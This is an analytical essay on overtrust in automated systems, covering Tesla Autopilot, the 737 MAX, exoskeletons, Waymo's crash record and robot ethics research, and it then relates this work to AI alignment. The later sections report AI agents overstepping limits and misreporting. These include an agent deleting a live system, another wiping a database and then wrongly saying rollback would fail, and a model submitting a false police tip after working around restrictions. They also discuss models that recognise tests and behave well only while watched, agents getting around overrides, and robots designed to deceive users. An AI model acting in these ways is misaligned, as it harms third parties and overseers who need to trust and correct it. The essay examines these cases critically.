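In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer turning left in front of it, killing the Tesla's driver. Borenstein and colleagues call this the first reported fatal accident involving a self-driving car. Tesla suggested that Autopilot might not have detected the white trailer against a bright sky. That may explain the software's mistake, but Tesla also expected the driver to watch the road.

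One crash can't establish that the driver's attention had drifted, but it is easy to see why it might have. Someone supervising a Level 2 car has almost nothing to do for long stretches, and watching the road rarely makes a difference. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), monotonous supervision can tire drivers' attention, and many of them trust these systems too much. A warning in the manual does little about this, because drivers read it once, if at all, and it has no effect after a hundred uneventful miles.

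Borenstein and colleagues mention that designers need to consider both the mean time between interventions and the mean time a person takes to intervene. Lengthening the first may also lengthen the second. A driver who has to correct the car every ten minutes stays alert, but one who has to do it once a year may be looking at a phone and may also be out of practice. At 60 miles per hour, a driver who needs five seconds to look up, understand the problem and act will travel 440 feet in that time. Each failure is therefore more dangerous when failures are rarer, though they may still do less harm in total.

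Engineers disagree about how to solve this. Some would keep the driver artificially engaged, and others would remove the driver from the task altogether.

### What designers can do

In their 2018 column, Borenstein and his co-authors assign most of the work of preventing overtrust to designers. They recommend leaving out humanlike features in at least some cases, because a robot that seems familiar may lead people to expect humanlike responses and underestimate the risk. This is sensible for care robots, but it can only be a small part of the answer, because people also overtrust systems without humanlike features, such as Autopilot.

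They also suggest that a machine should monitor whether its user is paying attention. After the 2016 crash, Elon Musk announced limits on how long Tesla drivers could take their hands off the wheel. But monitoring only helps if it has consequences the user cannot easily undo. George McGee's crash three years later shows how such limits can fail, since he could easily switch Autopilot back on after a strikeout.

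A third recommendation is for the system to alert its user when it is less certain, for example before a difficult left turn. The 737 MAX shows why it matters who receives the warning. A cockpit light was meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed. It worked only on planes with an optional package, which neither of the airlines whose planes crashed had bought, though Boeing had believed the light was standard on every MAX. In the redesign, Boeing made MCAS use both sensors and added a light for when they disagree. It also limited how far MCAS can move the tail and ensured that pilots can always override it. The limit and the override matter as much as the light, because a warning is of little use to pilots who can't act on it.

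Uncertainty warnings are also limited to the uncertainty a system can detect. If Tesla's account of the 2016 crash is right, the software did not detect the trailer, so it had no uncertainty to report to the driver. Designers can address some of these cases by describing the system's weak points in advance, which is the column's fourth recommendation. Users should have the chance to learn how a machine fails, and the machine should be able to explain its behaviour in terms they understand.

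Researchers need to test whether explanations and warnings improve calibration, and a rise in average trust is not enough to show it, because it could simply be more overtrust. A persuasive explanation might win people over without making the machine any more reliable, as the robot's well-timed apologies did in the Georgia Tech repair experiment. To show that an explanation improves calibration, researchers have to vary whether the machine is right and check that people follow it more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

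The recommendations also conflict. Borenstein and his co-authors want robots to seem less human, but they also want some robots to model their users' emotions, and they mention Pepper, a humanlike robot whose maker says it can read facial expressions. A robot that notices someone is upset may seem to care, which could increase the trust that reading emotions was meant to limit. Designers could avoid this by building systems that detect a user's state without responding in a humanlike way. For example, a car can use a dashboard camera to detect that a driver is drowsy and sound a plain alarm instead of speaking in a sympathetic voice.

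But hiding the monitoring makes the other problem, privacy, worse. The column suggests that some robots may need to detect whether a user is a child or has a physical or mental impairment, information many families would not want a manufacturer to hold. A machine could process this information on the spot and delete it, which is probably enough for a drowsiness alarm. However, deleting monitoring data would also have erased the record of McGee's strikeouts and so protected Tesla.

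### Training people to expect failure

Designers cannot do all of this alone. In their study of clinicians, Borenstein and his co-authors propose training for people who use exoskeletons. Manufacturers or the US Food and Drug Administration could require this training. Parents would learn about the device's limits before their child began wearing it. Children, parents and clinicians might also see or experience different kinds of failure under controlled conditions. Makers of adult exoskeletons already run certification courses for clinicians who want to prescribe the devices.

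The clinicians' answers suggest that this training should include people besides the wearer. Asked who should be notified first if a child got into a risky situation, 72% chose the parent or guardian and 17% the child. They disagreed about what the device should do. Nobody thought a visual warning would be best, 29% preferred a sound, and about 36% wanted the device to stop working, although that may be the worst option for a child halfway up a flight of stairs.

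It's unclear how well witnessing failures would work. Seeing the robot fail did not deter the volunteers in the mock fire, but it put off most participants in the virtual studies. So a demonstration might have no effect, or it might put a family off a useful device. A demonstration would probably work best if it resembled the failure the user is likely to face. Researchers would need to test this by watching what trained families do at home.

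Training also costs money, and the company that would have to provide it may prefer to call it unnecessary. For over a year after the Lion Air crash, Boeing maintained that pilots did not need simulator training for the redesigned MCAS. It changed its position in January 2020.

### Should driverless cars have stayed off the road?

In their most demanding proposal, made in 2017, Borenstein and colleagues argued that cars at Levels 3 to 5 should stay off public roads until they had been tested more thoroughly. Each company would have to show, in monitored trials on test tracks, that its cars would not make the roads less safe, taking into account encounters with human drivers and rival companies' cars. They compared these trials to the ones drug companies must run before selling a drug. Design engineers would share responsibility for the trials with managers and regulators.

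The evidence they gave does not fit the proposal very well. They cited accidents with automation at about Level 2 or 3, including the 2016 crash, in which a human was supposed to be supervising. Read literally, the proposal would have banned Level 4 cars, which do not depend on a supervisor, and left Level 2 systems on the road, although the handover problem is worst when a human has to supervise.

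A test track also can't provide the proof they ask for, at least about deaths. About 39,000 people die on US roads each year, over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, its death rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To show that its rate is no higher than the human one, the fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without killing anyone. A hundred cars circling a track day and night at 30 miles per hour would take more than nine years to do that, and the track would have no real pedestrians on it. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper whose abstract Bruce Schneier (2025) quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, concludes that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before release.

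The comparison with drugs supports a more gradual approach. Drug companies test a drug on a few people, then on more as the evidence improves, rather than proving it safe before anyone takes it. Waymo, which operates robotaxis in 15 US cities, describes a similar process of closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The comparison fails on consent, because pedestrians, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part.

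Waymo's record is now long enough to judge. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared its driverless cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even minor crashes that most people would never report to the police, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported, which is a partly subjective judgement. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

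Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the human benchmark over 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. That is about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. This variation is a reason not to guess which tasks will be hard for a machine, as in the invented example of left turns.

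Freeways may be the harder case for Waymo. Neither comparison includes human driving on freeways, and several of Waymo's recent failures happened there. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers 3,871 vehicles that could drive into freeway construction zones at speed. In April six Waymos passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

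The fix did not last, and in the autumn three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. California barred the company from its freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Paoletto reports that Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions there. At the end of the month, Waymo issued two recalls of all 4,488 of its driverless cars, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

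Other problems arose on ordinary roads. In December 2025 Waymo recalled cars that had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that one of its empty cars had detected flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and driven into it. NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo struck a child near a school in January 2026. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported that the injuries were minor.

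These failures are compatible with a very good average, but they show that cars running the same software can all make the same mistake, a risk the average can hide. Seven human drivers would be unlikely to steer between the same sort of cones on one day.

Keeping the cars off the road also does harm. The Governors Highway Safety Association, in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting a human driving record" of many thousands of deaths. By Waymo's figures, average human drivers covering the same distance as its cars would have had 841 more crashes with injuries. A ban would have led to fewer extra crashes than that, because many of the miles were driven with nobody in the car and some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, but the number is probably still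 in the hundreds.

Schneier also quotes a co-author of a forthcoming book on driverless cars, who argues that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as driverless car testing has caused. But researchers expect some patients to die in trials of treatments for deadly diseases, so they need to check whether more die than in the comparison group. For driverless cars, the comparison group is human drivers, and Waymo's cars do much better than they do on city streets.

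The 2017 proposal was reasonable when no such record existed, but it would now be hard to defend for Waymo's city driving. A narrower version, requiring companies to earn permission separately for each kind of road, is still persuasive. California's freeway ban is close to this, and is also a form of calibration by a regulator. Robotaxi passengers cannot take over the driving and can only decide whether to get in.

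Waymo's record doesn't justify trust in its competitors. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had thrown into its path. IIHS notes that companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and that only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate. Passengers and independent researchers therefore cannot tell how much trust any other robotaxi deserves. Regulators could change that by requiring companies to publish the miles they drive.

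## How does this position relate to concerns about the alignment of advanced AI?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. Waymo knows what its cars should do at a closed freeway lane, even if they sometimes fail to do it. Alignment researchers worry about systems that act more freely than a car and may pursue aims nobody wanted them to have. Some fear that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could escape human control and even cause human extinction.

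Borenstein does not seem to have published a view on concerns about the alignment of advanced AI. His CV on Georgia Tech's website, which runs to early 2023, lists no publication with "alignment", "superintelligence" or "extinction" in its title. It does list a 2018 talk with Herkert called "Ethics and Chatbots: Beyond Privacy and Rogue AI", but the title alone is not enough to infer a position. The comparison below is therefore an interpretation, and Borenstein might not accept it.

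Borenstein's most general remarks about AI are in the column *AI Ethics*, where Borenstein, Grodzinsky and colleagues (2021) discuss three issues that they expect to stay important. Borenstein and Howard wrote the part about who should take part when companies design AI. Designers are mostly computer scientists and engineers in wealthy regions, and they build their own values into systems without noticing. For example, a designer might find that a tool works well for women in general and never check whether it works for Black or Asian women. Borenstein and Howard want people from other disciplines, people from the Global South and future users to take part, so that AI is "more authentically aligned with what is good for humanity". They use "aligned" in its everyday sense. Alignment researchers would add that a system may fail to pursue goals that all the participants agreed on.

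### A robot that may lie about pills

Borenstein's work closest to alignment is a project with Arkin and Wagner on building ethics into robots. In the project, which the National Science Foundation funded from 2019, they study when a robot may deceive someone for that person's benefit. In one scenario, the robot could lose a board game to a child on purpose. In the other, it teaches an older adult to sort pills and could hide a mistake to keep the learner from giving up in frustration.

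Kantians hold that lying is always wrong, while utilitarians may accept such a lie if it does more good than harm. Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019), in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, planned to give a robot several ethical theories and let simulated moral emotions choose between them. They calculate empathy as *a*(*β* − *θ*), where *β* is how strongly the situation tends to cause empathy, *θ* is the robot's threshold, and *a*, between 0 and 1, is how much the situation calls for an empathic response. The formula gives the strength of the emotion, but no reason why a strong emotion should favour one theory over another. For example, a learner's frustration is a reason to be kind, but a mistake with pills is just as dangerous when the learner is frustrated.

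In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues describe a simpler design that leaves moral emotions for later. The robot starts with a preselected framework, which is either lay opinion or one of five theories (utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics). It classifies the learner's performance as acceptable or poor and their mood as calm or frustrated, then looks up the stored case that most resembles the current situation. Each case includes a probability for each action, which the researchers derived from surveys. The robot selects an action at random using these probabilities, then selects a gesture to express it. In their example, a calm learner who is performing acceptably puts pills in the wrong place. The robot consults its utilitarian cases, selects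 deception, and makes a happy movement as if the pills were in the right place.

Varying the robot's gestures keeps it from being monotonous, but there is no similar reason to vary its moral choice. If 70% of people would allow a lie and 30% would forbid it, a robot that lies 70% of the time follows neither group's view.

Lying also makes the robot's praise less informative. Suppose a learner gets 80 of 100 pills right, and the robot praises all 80 and half of the 20 mistakes. Then 10 of its 90 compliments are false, and a learner who believes them will trust the robot's feedback too much. Here the designers would have caused the overtrust on purpose.

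### Whose values should the robot follow?

The surveys were meant to give the robot a model of human moral judgement. Chen and colleagues collected 100 responses from ordinary adults online and 22 from ethics experts. *Informing a Robot Ethics Architecture through Folk and Expert Morality* explains that the experts judged what someone using a particular ethical framework would decide, rather than simply giving their own opinions. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022) reports wariness about deception among lay respondents and under four of the five theories when the learner was doing badly in the pill task.

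Borenstein and his co-authors do not think the views of ordinary people or ethics experts settle what is right. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* points out that even if most drivers break the speed limit, that doesn't make it ethical. Ethicists disagree profoundly, and the project counted any philosophy professor who taught ethics as an expert. The paper suggests looking for actions that both groups approve of, and starting with narrow situations such as board games. Where nobody agrees, the robot could do something that at least some people find reasonable, provided the stakes are low.

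This is a sensible way to start, but both groups could make the same mistake. The surveys also described interactions between people, and Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues (2023), in *From HHI to HRI*, call it "largely an open question" whether the answers carry over to robots. The people the robot would deceive also deserve a say by the 2021 column's standard, but a survey of adults in general may not include older people who struggle with their pills.

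Companies that train chatbots must also decide whose judgements a model should learn from. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* cites "Aligning AI With Shared Human Values", by Dan Hendrycks and others, as one attempt to program ethics into machines. But choosing the values is only part of alignment. The pill-sorting robot picks from a short list of actions that its designers wrote, so it can make a bad choice but cannot invent a new way to reach a goal. A system that finds its own methods may do things that no survey covered.

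In *Robots, Case-based Reasoning, and ChatGPT*, Arkin, Borenstein and colleagues later considered ChatGPT as a source of ethical judgements and raised concerns about its possible bias and lack of transparency. An engineer can trace the robot's choice back to a stored case and the survey answers behind it, which is much harder with a chatbot. Rogers, Webber and colleagues (2024) then compared people's views on robot deception with language models' recommendations in *What Should a Robot Do?*. The two agreed in high-risk scenarios, where both put safety first, but diverged notably in low-risk ones. Their agreement where mistakes matter most is reassuring, though a model that recommends honesty may not be honest when it acts.

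### Should anyone build an ethical robot?

Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner (2022) ask in *A Metaethical Reflection* whether their own project is a good idea. They note in its favour that a robot without constant supervision needs some way to avoid harm, and that a care robot that only avoids collisions may not notice that a resident is in danger. Their concerns are the lack of moral consensus, the difficulty of programming moral reasoning, and the effects on people, who may defer to a robot on important decisions instead of thinking for themselves. They also warn that more advanced reasoning may make a robot less predictable, and that it may behave differently outside the lab.

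They conclude that programming robots to follow laws or professional codes may be justifiable, but that there are too many concerns "at the present time" to deploy a robot that tries to reason ethically like a human. This doesn't rule out building one for research. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) adds a concern about misuse, since a robot that can work out how to help someone can also work out how to harm them, and it may be easy to change a helpful robot into a harmful one.

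### Overseers who defer and machines that may not

Borenstein's work and alignment research agree that a human supervisor adds little safety if they approve whatever the machine proposes. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that companies often use a required human review as a legal shield. For a review to be real, they say, the reviewer must know why an AI agent proposes an action and whether it is reversible, have time to think, and be able to stop it. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect, but it deleted and rebuilt a live system without asking anyone, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed user error because an engineer's permissions were too broad. Under the Rules, that mistake would not excuse the people who built an agent that treated deletion as a repair.

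Borenstein's cases mostly concern machines that malfunction or that people misunderstand. MCAS, for example, acted on a false sensor reading, and a correct one would have prevented this. Alignment researchers also worry about a system that perceives its situation correctly and competently pursues the wrong aim, which better sensors would only help it do.

Calibrating trust is also harder for such systems, because it relies on past behaviour as evidence of future behaviour. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful aim. A harmless model always passes the safety test, and a harmful one passes 20% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is harmful falls to 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. But if a harmful model can recognise the test and behave well until it is over, it always passes too, so the chance stays at 10%.

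Model outputs sometimes include statements that the model may be in a test. This makes good results less reassuring, though it does not prove that the model would behave worse elsewhere. Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner warn that lab behaviour may not carry over to more varied people and conditions. More varied tests would help with that problem, but may not help much if the model detects those tests too.

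Machines can also defer to people. Alignment researchers ask when a machine should let people correct it, retrain it or switch it off, and they call a machine that allows this corrigible. Boeing could make MCAS easier to correct by giving pilots a dependable override. But a capable agent may have a reason to get around an override, even if it has no desire to survive, because it can't finish its task if someone switches it off.

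Accepting correction can be the better policy even when people are wrong more often than the agent. Suppose an agent and its supervisor disagree 100 times, and the agent is right in 60 of them. Wrongly giving way does 1 unit of harm each time, perhaps through a delay, while wrongly resisting does 10, because nobody can stop the mistake. Always giving way then does 60 units of harm, and always resisting does 400. The agent also can't safely rely on its own estimate of how often it is right, since anything that distorted its aims may have distorted that estimate too.

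This argument is weaker when the person giving the orders is the danger. Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner ask whether a robot should restrain someone from harming others, and who should have the final say on what is more ethical, but they answer neither question. One compromise is to let a machine refuse to take part in harm but not resist being stopped. A care robot could then refuse to hand over a dangerous dose, but could not lock the door to keep someone from switching it off.

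### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

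Anthropic could have foreseen this kind of harm without foreseeing a false murder tip in particular. An agent that can submit forms on live websites will probably submit some it shouldn't. There was also a precedent for an agent ignoring restrictions. Medsker and Virmani describe how, in 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit wiped a database despite an explicit instruction not to touch it, then wrongly told its user that a rollback would not work.

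The danger of testing on the open internet goes back even further. In the 2021 column, Marty Wolf and Frances Grodzinsky criticise Microsoft for releasing its chatbot Tay to the public instead of testing it in a closed environment. Within a day, users had taught Tay to publish hate speech. Wolf and Grodzinsky also ask who protects internet users when a company draws them into its experiments. A university would normally need an ethics board's approval to experiment on people, and the Philadelphia police had not agreed to be part of an experiment.

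Anthropic is answerable under the Rules because it built the model, deployed it and was using it, so it cannot blame a careless customer as Tesla did. Rule 1 covers foreseeable effects whether or not anyone intended them, so the lack of intent is not an excuse either. Individual employees' responsibility would depend on who approved the access and what they knew. Anthropic called the impact minimal, which seems fair for a tip that ended up as spam, but a more believable tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

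To calibrate its trust in the model, Anthropic would have had to find out how reliably it stopped at restrictions before letting it submit anything to a real site. Written instructions could not replace this evidence, because it was uncertain whether the model would follow them. Medsker and Virmani recommend removing the relevant permissions instead, though a capable agent may find holes in technical barriers too. Anthropic also needed to notice failures quickly, since anyone relying on the model's record had an incomplete one for two months. The police, like the 737 MAX pilots, could not calibrate their trust at all.

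Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but a model may recognise a test more easily when the websites are imitations. Anthropic could instead let models read live pages but hold every submission until a person approves it. This would work only if that person actually checked the submissions.

### Do present harms and extinction risk compete for attention?

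Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that hundreds of prominent people signed a 2023 statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". According to TUN's *Georgia Tech Scholar*, Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, argues that such fears are largely misplaced and distract from practical problems, which targeted rules could address. He told Georgia Tech that computer scientists "are not very good at placing it into a social and historical context". Borenstein worked in the same school as Mueller, but this doesn't show that he agrees with him.

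In a 2023 Noema essay, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also worry that talk of a rogue superintelligence distracts from dangers such as mass surveillance and disinformation. They add that work on present concerns can help prevent long-term catastrophes too.

Mueller's worry that attention to extinction distracts from present harms is reasonable, because regulators have limited time. But he would need evidence that this attention has actually reduced work on present harms. Even if it has, that would not make extinction any less likely.

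The two kinds of work support each other only on some measures. Prompt incident reports and tight limits on what an agent may do would have helped in Philadelphia and would help with a much more dangerous system. But checking a hiring program for racial bias reveals little about whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and research on test recognition will not help a parent decide whether an exoskeleton is safe on the stairs.
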